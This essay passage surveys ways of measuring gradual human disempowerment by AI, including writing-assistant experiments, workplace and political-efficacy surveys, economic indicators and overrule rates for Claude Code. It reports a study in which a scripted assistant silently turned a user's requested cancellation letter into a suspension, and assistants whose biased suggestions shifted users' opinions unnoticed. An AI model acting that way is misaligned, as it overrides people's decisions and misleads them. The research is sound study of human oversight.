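Researchers can more easily compare what people feel with what happened to them when AI helps people write, because the researchers can control what the assistant suggests. In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (2024), Sterling Williams-Ceci, Maurice Jakesch and co-authors had people write about social issues with an assistant that proposed text favouring one side. Across two experiments with 2,582 participants, people's attitudes moved towards that side. Most did not realise that the suggestions were biased or had influenced them. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect.

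The approach goes back to a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and co-authors, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, in which 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them wrote with an assistant set up to argue for or against. Both their posts and their answers to an attitude survey shifted towards the assistant's position. In both studies, people took the survey right after writing, so the results do not show how long the change lasts.

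*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026) gives a plausible account of why people do not notice a loss of influence. Bhat interviewed 19 people about writing with AI and traced how ideas entered the text in 1,291 writing sessions. Reading suggestions and deciding whether to accept them had become a central part of the work, replacing some of the effort of coming up with ideas and sentences. The writers still felt in full control because they could, in principle, edit anything.

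Participants in the French flight simulator also usually took the last step themselves, yet they felt less responsible as the computer took over. One possible reason is that they saw the computer make one complete decision, while a writer using AI accepts a phrase here and a sentence there, and each one looks like her own choice. Most writers also can't compare the text with a version they wrote alone.

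These results are a problem for opinion polls as well as for surveys of perceived freedom and control. Measuring human influence requires knowing what people want, and polls are one of the main ways to find out. If a pollster had asked Williams-Ceci's participants about the issue straight after they wrote, some would have given the assistant's view as their own. A government that acted on the poll would appear to be following the public, although the company that ran the assistant had influenced the public's answers.

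Even people who know about a distortion may accept it. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 2,939 people write paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI help. Another 11,091 people described the writers after reading the paragraphs, without knowing which ones had AI help. Writers who used AI came across as more opinionated, more competent, more positive and from more privileged groups. They objected to many of these changes, but still preferred the AI-assisted text after the researchers made them aware of the changes. When the researchers used the data to train models that rewarded less distorted text, users accepted the results less readily.

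This may be a sensible trade, since a person might willingly seem a little more opinionated to seem more competent. Satisfaction therefore cannot show whether people are unaware of a change or have knowingly put up with it. Finding out would require a question about the change itself, such as whether the text expresses the writer's views.

### A letter that changes the decision

The writing assistants changed opinions while people were still forming them, but Wei Yang's *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) studied an assistant that changed a decision after the person had made it. In the study, 360 American adults managed an imaginary $10,000 investment in a startup. They first worked with an assistant on a letter that encouraged other investors to join. Later in the story, the main investor pulled out $6,000, and the participants chose to withdraw completely and told the assistant to write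 a cancellation letter. Yang scripted all the assistant's replies.

Sixty people asked their assistant for a letter cancelling the investment and received one that kept it pending instead. Nothing marked the change, but the whole letter was on the screen, and participants could send it, ask for changes or hold it back. Forty-five sent a letter that suspended the investment. Seven sent a cancellation, which they could get by objecting to what the letter said, and eight sent nothing. Among another 60 people, whose assistant wrote what they had asked for, 53 sent the cancellation.

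Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how much the assistant had tried to change their minds. The average was 2.37 for people who got the altered letter and 2.57 for people who got the letter they had asked for, a difference that chance could easily explain. In the other four groups, the assistant openly questioned the decision or first asked whether the participant wanted to hear its view. Their average ratings were between 3.90 and 4.60, although every letter they sent carried out the cancellation.

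This question would have flagged the wrong assistants if it had been used to detect a loss of decision authority. People answered it quite accurately, since an assistant that argues with a decision is trying to change it. But their answers reflected open disagreement, and there was none when the letter was altered. Questions about whether an AI system pressures or interferes with people are likely to have the same bias, because they will detect systems that object and miss systems that quietly do something other than what the person decided.

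Some of the 45 people may have noticed the change and decided that a suspension was better, so the experiment does not prove that they all overlooked it. Afterwards, 34 said they wanted to suspend the investment, and 11 still wanted to cancel it. Yang asked about their intentions only after they had sent the letter, so the 34 may have changed their minds before sending it or adjusted their views to fit what they had done. Changes of mind were common even with the assistant that simply obeyed, where 43 percent ended up preferring a suspension. The 11 are the clearest cases of people whose actions did not match their wishes. The money was also imaginary, and people might read a letter about their own savings more carefully.

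### Email replies from multiple-choice questions

People reported a loss of control in an experiment on formal email. Miura, Matsumoto and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions*, built a system that turns an incoming email into multiple-choice questions. If a manager asks an employee to join a committee, the system asks whether she is willing and offers "yes" and "no" as answers. It then writes the whole reply, which she can edit before sending it.

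Twelve Japanese adults each answered six emails with this multiple-choice system, six by writing their own instructions for an AI model and six without AI. After each set, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they felt that they had written the replies and controlled the content. Both ratings were lowest with the multiple-choice system, and the differences from the other two methods were statistically significant. Yet they were most satisfied with that system, worked faster with it and found the task less demanding.

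If the researchers had asked only about satisfaction, as Gallup does, they would have recorded an improvement. The experiment was small, but it compared each person with herself, and people's answers to the two kinds of question clearly differed.

The loss was less obvious in ordinary use. Miura and colleagues then gave the system to people to use with their own email for five days, and interviewed eight who had used it for formal messages. Three said they felt less agency and control. One described a shift from being an author to being an editor, and another compared the work to an assembly line. The other five noticed no change, which they attributed to checking the text carefully, replacing words they would not normally use or caring about the content. Unlike the earlier participants, the interviewees had not just written replies in two other ways, which may explain the difference, although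 interviews and rating scales may also produce different answers.

The participants in these studies may not have lost any decision authority. They chose whether to accept an invitation, could add answers of their own and could rewrite every line. They may instead have lost authorship, in the sense of finding the words, which some of them did not value in a formal email. One said he had never meant to express his individuality there. If so, the lower ratings accurately reflected how the work had changed but were a false alarm about control. The risk of losing control comes later. One participant worried that she might eventually trust the system enough to stop checking the emails she sent or received, and her power to change the text would then no longer affect what went out.

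### Asking directly about control over AI

For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 U.S. adults in August 2024 and, separately, about 1,000 AI experts. Fifty-nine percent of the public said they had not much or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, compared with 46 percent of the experts. When asked whether they would like more control over how AI is used in their lives or were comfortable with the amount they had, 55 percent of the public and 57 percent of the experts wanted more. Pew surveyed the public again in June 2025, and about six in ten wanted more control.

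These answers are much less favourable than Americans' answers to Gallup's freedom question. People can evidently be content with their choices in general and still feel they have little say over AI, so a direct question detects a concern that the general one misses.

It is less clear what this question measures. Customers don't choose whether a bank uses AI to look for fraud, just as they don't choose whether it uses computers, and few people would call that a loss of influence if the law could still forbid it. Answers also depend on whether people know where AI is used and on what they have read about it. The experts, who presumably knew more about both, felt more in control than the public, perhaps because many of them help build the systems. And since well over half the public already reported little or no control in 2024, that share has limited room to grow.

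Pew's first question is about control over whether AI is used, and the second is about how much control people want. Neither covers whether anyone can change what a system decides. The nurse had no say in whether the hospital bought its scheduling software, so she would report no control over its use from the day it arrived. She would give the same answer if her manager could overrule the software.

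## Survey questions about specific decisions at work and in politics

Questions about AI are too new to show changes in people's answers over decades. Researchers have asked people in Britain about their influence over their jobs since the early 1990s, and people in the United States about their say in government since 1952. Answers to both have become much less favourable, so researchers can check whether answers to more general questions declined too.

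### Four questions about the job

The Skills and Employment Survey has interviewed a national sample of British workers every few years since 1986. Interviewers ask how much influence people have over how hard they work, which tasks they do, how they do them and the quality standards they work to. Gallie, Felstead and colleagues (2025), in *What is Happening to Participation at Work?*, call this influence task discretion. They score each answer from 4 ("a great deal") to 1 ("not much at all"), average the four scores and round the result, counting a 4 as high discretion.

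Suppose the nurse reports a great deal of influence over her tasks, methods and standards, and a fair amount over how hard she works. Her average is 3.75, which counts as high discretion. Then the hospital introduces software that tells her which patient to see next, and she lowers her answer about tasks to "not much". Her average drops to 3.25, and she leaves the high-discretion group even if she still likes her job. If another system later dictated her methods, the percentage with high discretion would not change, because she has already left the group. None of the four questions covers when people work, so her score did not change when software took over the roster.

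The share of British employees with high discretion at work fell from 62 percent in 1992 to 44 percent in 2012 and 34 percent in 2024. Nearly all of the drop from 62 to 44 percent happened by 2001, and the share then stayed level until 2012. Each round surveyed about 3,000 employees, so chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about three points between rounds.

Separate questions about specific decisions at work show where influence was shrinking. According to Wired-Gov's *More work, less say*, the share of workers with a great deal of influence over how they did their tasks fell by five percentage points between 2012 and 2017. The share with a great deal of influence over which tasks they did fell by three points over the same period, and by 13 points since 1992.

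Workers might report less discretion because they expect more, even if their jobs haven't changed. More of them had been to university by 2024, and graduates may expect more say. However, the number of graduates also grew between 2001 and 2012, when task discretion was level. Professionals and managers also report much more discretion than shop workers and machine operators, which suggests that the answers reflect real differences between jobs. Between 2017 and 2024, discretion fell particularly sharply among associate professionals (a group that includes technicians) and among caring and sales staff.

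The survey doesn't establish why discretion fell. Most of the decline came before modern AI. In a 2025 piece for IPA, a British organisation that promotes employee involvement, Gallie calls for an investigation of the causes. Managers did not simply hand the decisions to teams. The share of employees working in teams rose from 43 percent in 2001 to 62 percent in 2024, but the share in teams with a significant say over their work fell from 22 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2024.

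### Consultation without influence

The British survey also asks about decisions beyond a person's own tasks. In 2024, 74 percent of employees said management held meetings where they could express their views, the highest figure so far. Only 28 percent said they had a great deal or quite a lot of say over decisions that affected their work, down from 37 percent in 2001. Gallie reports that about half of employees have seen such meetings mainly as a way for managers to pass information down.

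A pollster who asked only whether employees had a chance to speak would have recorded an improvement. But the nurse's ward could hold a monthly meeting about the roster without gaining any decision authority over it. Pollsters therefore also need to ask whether speaking makes a difference. They need to ask the same about voting, because elections would continue in most accounts of gradual disempowerment.

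### What the general questions registered

Employees with more discretion are happier with their jobs. In 2024, 64.4 percent of those with high discretion were completely or very satisfied, compared with 46 percent of other employees. This gap is large, but it would barely affect the national figure for job satisfaction.

Suppose discretion causes the whole gap of about 18 points in satisfaction between employees with high discretion and the rest. The high-discretion share fell by ten points between 2012 and 2024, which would lower overall satisfaction by a tenth of 18 points, or just under two points. A change that small could easily be due to chance. The full fall of 28 points since 1992 would lower satisfaction by only about five points. Even these estimates are probably too high, since contented people may be more inclined to say they have influence.

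Economists Francis Green and Nicholas Tsitsianis found in 2005 that job satisfaction in Britain had fallen modestly during the 1990s, which they attributed to harder work and declining task discretion. Job satisfaction therefore fell as employees lost influence, but too little for anyone to infer how much influence they were losing.

Other answers are also favourable despite low discretion. Zhou, Davies and colleagues report in *What Makes Work Meaningful?* that nearly 70 percent of employees in the 2024 survey found their work meaningful. *Bringing work home*, a press release from WISERD, the research institute that published the survey's findings, says that only 5 percent of workers questioned the value of their jobs. The questions about meaning were new in 2024, so there is no trend in the answers to compare with the trend in discretion.

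Satisfaction with freedom in the United Kingdom fell by 13 points between 2006 and 2025, so Gallup's freedom question did not miss the decline in discretion at work entirely. But the series started after the steep drop in discretion of the 1990s, and work can explain only part of the later fall. Employees make up roughly half of the adults Gallup interviews, so even if ten in every hundred employees had switched from satisfied to dissatisfied, the figure would have fallen by only about five points. The other eight points must have other causes, such as household finances, and most of the five might too. Someone who saw only the answers to the freedom question would know that something had got worse but would have no particular reason to look at people's jobs.

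### Asking what sets the pace

The British questions measure how much influence an employee has, but they don't identify who or what has the rest. A nurse with little say over her tasks could be following software, a strict manager or a new law. The European Working Conditions Survey, which the EU agency Eurofound has run since the early 1990s, asks workers whether they can choose or change the order of their tasks, their methods and their speed. It comes closer to identifying the cause because it has also asked whether their pace depends on colleagues, customers, targets, a boss or the speed of a machine.

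The question "Can you change it?" is close to the definition of human influence, because it concerns what would happen if the worker wanted something different. A worker who likes the order of her tasks can still answer that she cannot change it. Other surveys, like the British one, ask how much influence workers have. The word "influence" is vaguer, and a worker might claim a lot of it because she agrees with how the work is organised. SOLAS's *Autumn Skills Bulletin 2024*, from the Irish training agency, uses an EU-wide set of questions on job skills to compare how far workers in Ireland and the rest of the EU believe they can influence how they carry out their tasks.

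The question about machine speed suits an assembly line better than algorithmic management, in which software assigns, monitors or evaluates people's work. For *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed managers at more than 6,000 firms in six countries. Managers often said that these tools improved their decisions and job satisfaction, but their concerns included unclear accountability and difficulty following the tools' logic. The people whose work the software assigns might answer differently.

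### "People like me don't have any say"

In politics, the nearest equivalent to task discretion is external political efficacy, a person's belief that the government responds to people like them. Political scientists distinguish it from internal efficacy, a person's confidence in their own understanding of politics. Since 1952 the American National Election Studies, an academic survey, has asked people whether they agree that "people like me don't have any say about what the government does". It also asks whether they agree that public officials don't care much what people like them think.

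*Public opinion trends in American society* (Druckman, Brocheux and colleagues, 2026) combines the two statements into an index that runs from 0 for someone who accepts both to 100 for someone who rejects both. The average was 67.8 in 1952, 46.8 in 2000 and 22.1 in 2024, and it has fallen steadily since a brief rise in the 1990s.

Americans' answers about their own lives changed far less. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their family income relative to other families' at an average of 2.92 in both 1972 and 2024. Average happiness, on a scale from 1 to 3, fell from 2.19 in 2018 to 2.03 in 2024, and satisfaction with household finances also dropped a little. Relative disempowerment would produce this pattern, in which people's personal circumstances stayed about the same while their sense of having a say fell sharply. But so would many other developments, and Druckman and colleagues suggest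 demographic change, a transformed media environment and growing inequality as possible causes.

Changes in the survey could account for some of the decline. The researchers added the option "neither agree nor disagree" in 1988, according to *I don't make the rules, part 2* (2021), a post on the social science blog Just the Social Facts. If 60 of 100 people reject the statement, scoring 100 points each, and 40 accept it, scoring 0, the average is 60. If 20 of the first group and 10 of the second then choose the new middle option, worth 50 points, the average falls to 55 although nobody has changed their mind. The wording of the companion item also changed slightly in the early 1990s, according to *Public Offices Don't Care*, a web page that charts the item. Both changes came before 2000, so neither can explain why the index halved between 2000 and 2024.

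Falling response rates are harder to dismiss. In 1976, 70 percent of the people researchers approached took part, compared with 61 percent in 2000 and 33 percent of those approached for face-to-face interviews in 2024. If people who feel ignored by the government also refuse surveys, the true decline is steeper than the recorded one. The researchers also introduced online interviews in 2012, but the trend looks much the same among people interviewed in person.

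Differences between groups are some evidence that the answers once tracked influence. Black Americans used to report lower political efficacy than white Americans, which fits the fact that most Black people in the South could not vote in 1952. That gap has since disappeared as average efficacy has fallen. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 let millions of people vote who had been unable to, yet efficacy is now much lower than it was before the Act. At least part of the fall therefore does not seem to reflect a loss of influence, and the same may be true of the shift in locus of control over much the same period.

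Education used to make a large difference to the answers. In the early surveys, more than 90 percent of college graduates rejected the statement that they had no say. Just the Social Facts finds that efficacy has since declined among both graduates and other Americans, and that graduates' lead narrowed in 2012 and 2016. *Persistent class gaps in perceptions of political voice* (Rennwald and Pontusson 2021) examines how income, education and occupation affect answers to the same statement in nineteen democracies. As the title suggests, class can still matter even though American graduates' lead has narrowed.

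Two other features limit the index as a warning sign of gradual disempowerment. It has little room left to fall, since an average of 22 means that most people already give negative answers. Like locus-of-control scores, it was also getting worse before AI could have had much effect, falling by about one point a year.

The phrase "any say" is extreme, and someone may agree with the statement just to express annoyance with the government. The General Social Survey's version, *poleff11*, offers five answers from strong agreement to strong disagreement, which separates mild discontent from firm belief. Since 1964, the American National Election Studies (ANES) has also included a question on how much elections make the government pay attention to what people think. This question suits the purpose better because it is about whether a particular mechanism works. But none of these questions names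 a decision. A more specific one might be whether the council would keep a local hospital open if most residents wanted it to.

### Whose preferences policy follows

Researchers need a separate measure of how much policy responds to what people want to tell whether Americans who report having no say in government are right. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page produced the best-known estimate in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They used 1,779 national survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked whether people favoured a proposed policy change. For each question, they estimated support among people at the middle of the income distribution (average citizens) and among people richer than 90 percent of the population (economic elites). They also recorded how many powerful interest groups supported and opposed the change, and whether the government adopted it within four years.

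They then used regression, which estimates how closely an outcome follows each of several factors while holding the others constant. The table gives the coefficients that Bashir (2015) reprints in a review of the study. A coefficient of zero means that the outcome does not follow that group's preferences.

| Whose preferences | Each group considered alone | All three considered together |
|---|---|---|
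| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Economic elites | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

In Gilens and Page's analysis, average citizens seem to have a lot of influence when considered alone, but nearly all of it disappears once elites and interest groups are included. In their model, the chance that the government adopts a change rises from about 18 percent when one in five affluent people favours it to about 45 percent when four in five do. For average citizens, the chance stays at around 30 percent however many of them favour it. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens get the policies they favour mainly when richer people or organised groups want them too.

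The estimate relies on cases where average citizens and elites disagree, and the two groups were on opposite sides of only 185 of the 1,779 questions. If a tenant and her landlord voted the same way in 95 ballots out of 100, you could tell whose vote counted only from the other five. The two groups' measured preferences had a correlation of 0.94, which fell to 0.78 after Gilens and Page adjusted for their estimate of the errors shared by both groups' survey results.

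Bashir tested whether the method was reliable under these conditions. He ran a similar regression on simulated data in which he knew each group's true influence and kept the correlation at 0.78. When he set the true coefficient for average citizens to 0.4, more than half the figure for elites, the regression still estimated it as essentially zero in over 20 percent of trials. The problem disappeared when he set the correlation lower. A value near zero is still the better guess for average citizens, though a weak one, because a true coefficient of about 0.4 was only around 40 percent as likely as 0.03 to produce the published numbers.

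Bashir also found that average citizens got their way in 47 percent of the 185 disagreements and elites in 53 percent. In 2017 the political scientists Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reported the same close split, and stressed that the middle and the rich agree on about nine in ten issues. Peter Enns had argued in 2015 that because the two groups' preferences are so similar, policy that follows the rich will usually be close to what the middle wants.

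These counts measure how often people get what they want, not how much influence they have. The government made no full change in 1,191 of the 1,779 cases, so a group that opposed every proposal would have got its way two-thirds of the time without any influence. Bashir notes that when the two groups disagreed, average citizens were more likely than elites to prefer the status quo, so some of their wins may have come from the general difficulty of changing policy.

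Gilens similarly argued in his reply to Enns that if citizens get what they want only because rich people happen to agree, they will lose it once the rich change their minds. For gradual disempowerment, this matters more than how often citizens get what they want, because people could get good outcomes for years only because AI systems happened to agree with them. Enns and the others did establish that the rich do not simply overrule everyone else, contrary to what some newspapers had claimed.

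Some findings hold on both sides of the debate. Policy does not follow anyone's preferences very closely, since the full model explains only about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes. When at least 80 percent of average citizens favoured a change, the government adopted it only 47 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for elites. Interest groups appear to matter, although Bashir questions whether business groups have more influence than the same number of mass-membership groups. How much independent influence average citizens have remains unsettled.

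The studies therefore can't show whether people's declining sense of political influence matched a real loss of it. If Gilens and Page are right, Americans who now say they have no influence are nearly right. But their estimate pools two decades into one figure, so it doesn't show whether average citizens had more influence in 1952, when most people said they had some. Testing this would require a measure of government responsiveness for each decade and survey answers from the same years.

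### When the respondent no longer makes the decision

Questions about how much discretion employees have over their tasks have an advantage over questions about government, because employees see the decisions being made. A nurse finds out whether she can change the order of her rounds the first time she tries, but voters rarely get such a direct test of their influence.

Survey answers rely on people's experience, which becomes a weakness when AI takes over a decision but leaves the person in place. Suppose a bank employee signs every loan that a program recommends. If an interviewer asks how much influence she has over which loans the bank makes, she may say "a great deal", since no loan goes out without her signature. Over time, though, she may come to approve the program's decisions without any check that could change them. The interviewer would learn more by asking when she last rejected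 a recommendation and whether her rejection stood. If she has never rejected one, she doesn't know whether a rejection would stand, and the bank's records would be a better source.

The Skills and Employment Survey interviews only people in work, so it would miss people who are out of work because AI replaced them. Suppose 34 of 100 employees have high discretion, and a company then automates 20 of the jobs with low discretion. The share of remaining employees with high discretion rises to 34 out of 80, or 42.5 percent, although nobody has gained influence and 20 people have lost their jobs. Researchers could avoid this error by following the people who lost their jobs, or by reporting the number of people with high discretion as a share of all adults.

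Staff turnover also makes it harder for researchers to reconstruct a loss of influence from employees' memories. If a workplace replaces one-fortieth of its staff each year, then twenty years after it adopts the software, half the staff will never have worked there without it, and the others may misremember how much say they used to have. It is best to ask about a decision before an AI system takes it over, and to repeat the question in the same words afterwards.

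## Indicators that record who decides

Employees and voters can report a loss of influence only if they have noticed it. Researchers could also record who earns income, who makes decisions and who writes laws. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) proposes such indicators for the economy, culture and politics. The paper presents them as a research agenda and gives few figures, so each indicator needs a definition and data before anyone can judge how well it would work.

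### Labour's share of output

The oldest indicator on the list is the labour share, the percentage of output that workers receive in pay and benefits. It matters in the theory because most people get their spending money from work, and what they buy influences what firms produce. If AI replaced workers and nothing else changed, people would lose their bargaining power as employees and much of their influence as customers.

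The labour share in the United States was 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It was 63.9 percent in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* (2026). FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) shows that the latest figure is 1.6 percent lower than a year earlier. That is a drop of just under one percentage point, about twice the average yearly decline since 2000.

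One year is too short to show that the decline has sped up, and the recent figures keep changing. The Bureau put the second quarter at 52.8 percent in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026), but by November it called 53.0 percent the lowest on record, so it must have revised the earlier figure upwards.

The choice of measure matters even more. The Bureau's series covers businesses outside farming, which produce about 76 percent of GDP, and it shows a long decline in labour's share. Kulveit and colleagues cite a series for the whole economy, in which the share has stayed around 60 percent for over a century. The two differ partly because statisticians value much of the government's output at what it pays its staff, which keeps the whole-economy share up.

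The labour share was falling long before AI could have had much effect, a weakness it shares with locus-of-control scores. GDN Online attributes the decline to weaker unions and globalisation, among other causes. The labour share can also miss a loss of influence completely. The bank employee who signs every loan that a program recommends still draws a salary that counts towards labour's share, although the program makes the decisions. Davidson argues that people could also earn less from work and keep their influence through investments and taxes. US consumer spending has stayed near 70 percent of GDP, so households' weight as customers has not obviously shrunk along with labour's share.

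### AI's share of output

Kulveit and colleagues also want statisticians to measure AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital. Existing accounts can't do this because AI is not a separate input in them. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues explain that it is embedded in software, computing equipment and data. When a firm replaces a clerk with an AI service, the money for the clerk's wages goes to a software company, which spends some on its own staff and keeps some as profit.

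Official statisticians are a long way from filling the gap. In *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP*, Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026) describe the problem from inside the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates American GDP. Its tables have separate product categories for three types of powered circular saw blade for woodworking, but none solely for AI. New government surveys could provide one, but that would take many years.

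*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) comes closest to giving a figure. Korinek and McKelvey imagine every data centre and AI laboratory in the United States on an island that buys electricity and human labour from the mainland. The island's GDP is what it produces minus what it buys. For 2025, they add $110 billion of computing used to develop models and $164 billion of revenue from AI services, then subtract $12 billion for power and $11 billion for labour. The result is about $250 billion, up 145 percent in a year. That is less than 1 percent of American GDP and about equal to the revenue of the country's scheduled passenger airlines.

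Most of these numbers depend on rough assumptions. Companies rarely publish how they divide their computing between developing models and serving customers, so Korinek and McKelvey assume an even split. They also assume that AI services sell for one and a half times the cost of the computing used to provide them.

Falling prices make AI's share harder to interpret. When Korinek and McKelvey adjust for how much more AI a dollar buys each year, AI output in 2025 comes to $31 trillion in 2023 dollars, more than the American economy produced in 2023. Neither the share nor the adjusted output measures influence. A system that decides who gets a mortgage might cost a bank a few cents per application, so it would add almost nothing to AI's share. A large share could come from machines that do exactly what people ask.

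### Corporate decisions and unsupervised spending

Two of the proposed indicators come closer to measuring who has authority over decisions. One is the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. To calculate it, researchers would need a list of what counts as major, such as acquisitions, plant closures and changes of supplier, and evidence of who settled each decision. Board minutes would show who had the formal right to approve a decision, but an executive may have approved the only option that the software put forward.

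Researchers have paid little attention to who makes decisions, even in the workplace. Espinal Maya (2026), in *From Automation to Augmentation*, reviewed 120 papers on human-centred work with technology. Only 14 provided direct evidence on who holds decision authority, while 87 dealt with workers' wellbeing and other psychological and social outcomes. He proposes a 36-item questionnaire for firms that includes decision authority, but no firm has tried it yet, and it would rely on firms' own reports about themselves.

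The fraction also depends on how researchers count decisions. Suppose a bank's board votes once to let software settle small loans, and the software then settles 1,000 of them. AI made 1,000 of the 1,001 decisions, but the board made the one that allowed the rest and may be able to reverse it. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (Shu and Wei, 2026) offers a way to weight the count. It multiplies the rate at which a system makes decisions by the average impact of each decision, the number of places where it takes effect, and the fraction of decisions that take effect without substantive reversal from outside. A system that only gives advice scores zero on the last factor and therefore zero overall. The formula is purely theoretical, and no obvious unit of impact covers both a loan and a factory closure.

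The other indicator is unsupervised AI spending, the money AI systems commit without a person approving the purchase. Payment records would show the amounts, but usually not whether anyone looked at a purchase first. The companies that supply the AI can't always tell either. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by AI agents, which are systems that use tools to run code, send messages, and do other tasks. One group of agents was trading cryptocurrency for profit with little human direction, but Anthropic could not determine whether the trades were real or simulated.

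Even a reliable total of unsupervised spending could be misleading. A man who lets an agent spend up to $50 a week on groceries doesn't approve any of the purchases, but he set the limit and can cancel the arrangement. If he instead clicked "confirm" on everything a shopping assistant suggested, none of that spending would count as unsupervised, although he might have less influence over what he buys.

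### Content, legislation and policy

For culture, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the share of widely consumed content that is created mainly by humans. This means sampling what audiences read and watch, because a measure based on what is published can greatly overstate AI's share of what people find. In 2025 Graphite, a marketing company, ran a sample of English-language web articles through a program that detects AI writing and classed about half of the new ones as AI-generated. Among articles that appeared in Google's search results, the figure was about 14 percent.

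The share of cultural work made by humans is hard to measure because detection programs make mistakes and much writing has no single author, such as the work of the people Bhat interviewed about writing with AI. The share can also be high while people have little influence over culture, if recommendation systems choose which human work anyone sees. It can fall without a loss of influence if readers knowingly pick AI-written stories because they like them.

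The indicator for legislation is its complexity, a proxy for whether people can understand it. Researchers can count a law's words and cross-references and measure how deeply its subsections are nested. Daniel Katz, Corinna Coupette and co-authors did this for federal statutes in the United States and Germany from 1994 to 2018 and found that both had grown considerably larger and more interconnected. So this indicator, too, was rising before AI systems drafted any laws.

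AI could also make laws shorter and plainer while moving the details into software. The score would improve, but citizens would be less able to find out what the rules are. A more direct measure would be to have people read a law without help and ask them what it allows in a particular case. This would show how many people cannot navigate the law without AI assistance, which Kulveit and colleagues worry about.

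AI's role in law and policy is the broadest of the political indicators. Governments could list the AI systems they use and what each one decides. The US government publishes inventories of how its agencies use AI, and the 2024 edition had more than 1,700 entries. But the number of entries doesn't show how much each one matters, since a program that sorts emails counts the same as one that flags benefit claims for refusal.

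Such lists also depend on officials reporting their use of AI. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed an ordinance about stolen water meters. The councillor who proposed it revealed only afterwards that ChatGPT had written the text, so an inventory would have missed it. Yet he chose the aim, his colleagues voted for the content, and the council could repeal the ordinance at the next session, so it isn't clear that anyone lost influence. Kulveit and colleagues would also track how effectively traditional democratic mechanisms influence outcomes. The nearest existing data are Gilens and Page's estimates of policy responsiveness.

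### Delegation that people can take back

The Porto Alegre ordinance illustrates the main objection to these indicators, raised in the forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*. Many proposed measures record how much people use AI without distinguishing uses that give people more power from uses that take it away. If everyone used AI to write all their code, they would not necessarily be disempowered, and many would welcome the help. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, listing how to distinguish helpful augmentation from the displacement of human influence among their open research questions.

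The definition of human influence suggests a way to distinguish delegating a decision from losing influence over it. People who delegate a decision keep their influence if they can inspect what the system does, overrule it in a particular case and take the work back altogether.

Suppose two hospitals use the same scheduling software for every roster. Both would score 100 percent on any measure of adoption, but only the nurse's hospital has lost decision authority over its rosters. Her manager can't find out why the list never offers fixed night teams, can't change it and no longer has anyone who knows how to draw up a roster by hand. In the other hospital, the manager can see the software's rules, and when he moves two nurses to the same nights, the change holds. His staff also draw up one month's roster themselves each spring.

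Reading a system's rules isn't always enough to inspect it. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests checking whether people can predict what a system will do. It gives the example of a remote control for the universe with unlabelled buttons, whose owner could change anything but would have very little power to get what she wanted. A hospital could test this by giving the manager next month's staffing requests, asking him what the software will do with them, and comparing his answer with the actual list.

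The test also has to specify who can do these things. The second manager could overrule the software and still ignore his nurses, leaving them no better off than the nurses in the first hospital. If power concentrated in a small group, as Davidson expects, the executives could inspect, overrule and withdraw their AI systems whenever they liked, but the public could not. If a few people can reverse a delegation, the record of it is evidence that those few have influence.

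### How often people overrule a system

The overrule rate is the percentage of a system's decisions that people reject or change. It is attractive because software often records it automatically. Some of the best recent figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which used to ask users by default to approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of these requests but rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent presented for tasks.

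These users seem to have focused on the decisions that mattered more to them. Because small actions greatly outnumber plans, a single overrule rate for all requests would be close to 3 percent, which would suggest that users accept almost everything. An indicator based on overrule rates should therefore use separate rates for large and small decisions.

People can also supervise an agent without approving each step. In its earlier measurements, Anthropic found that new users let the agent run with no approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent among users with around 750 sessions behind them. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work between the moment the agent starts and the moment it stops.)

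Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent: instead of checking each action beforehand, they watch and step in when needed. The Decoder is more skeptical, noting that experienced users grant more freedom without intervening much more often. Four extra interruptions per hundred turns is a modest increase, and not all interruptions are corrections. The most common reason, in 32 percent of cases, was to supply missing technical context or make a correction, but 17 percent of interruptions were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who dislike the agent also tend to stop using it, so those who reach 750 sessions are not typical of everyone who started.

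Some human review happens only because the agent asks for it. On complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. This is useful, but if people mostly review what a system raises, they have little influence over the rest.

The evidence is less certain outside Claude Code. Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 73 percent of actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. The figure was 87 percent for the simplest tasks and 67 percent for complex ones, so people were less involved where their judgement might have mattered more. An AI model classified each action from the limited information available, so it could have missed a person's later review. "Involvement" also covers everything from careful review to a click.

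### A low overrule rate has two explanations

People may rarely overrule a system because it is rarely wrong or because they have stopped checking. At Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. Staff probably stepped in less because there was less to correct, but the number would also have fallen if they had become careless.

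If reviewers never reject a good recommendation, the relationship is simple:

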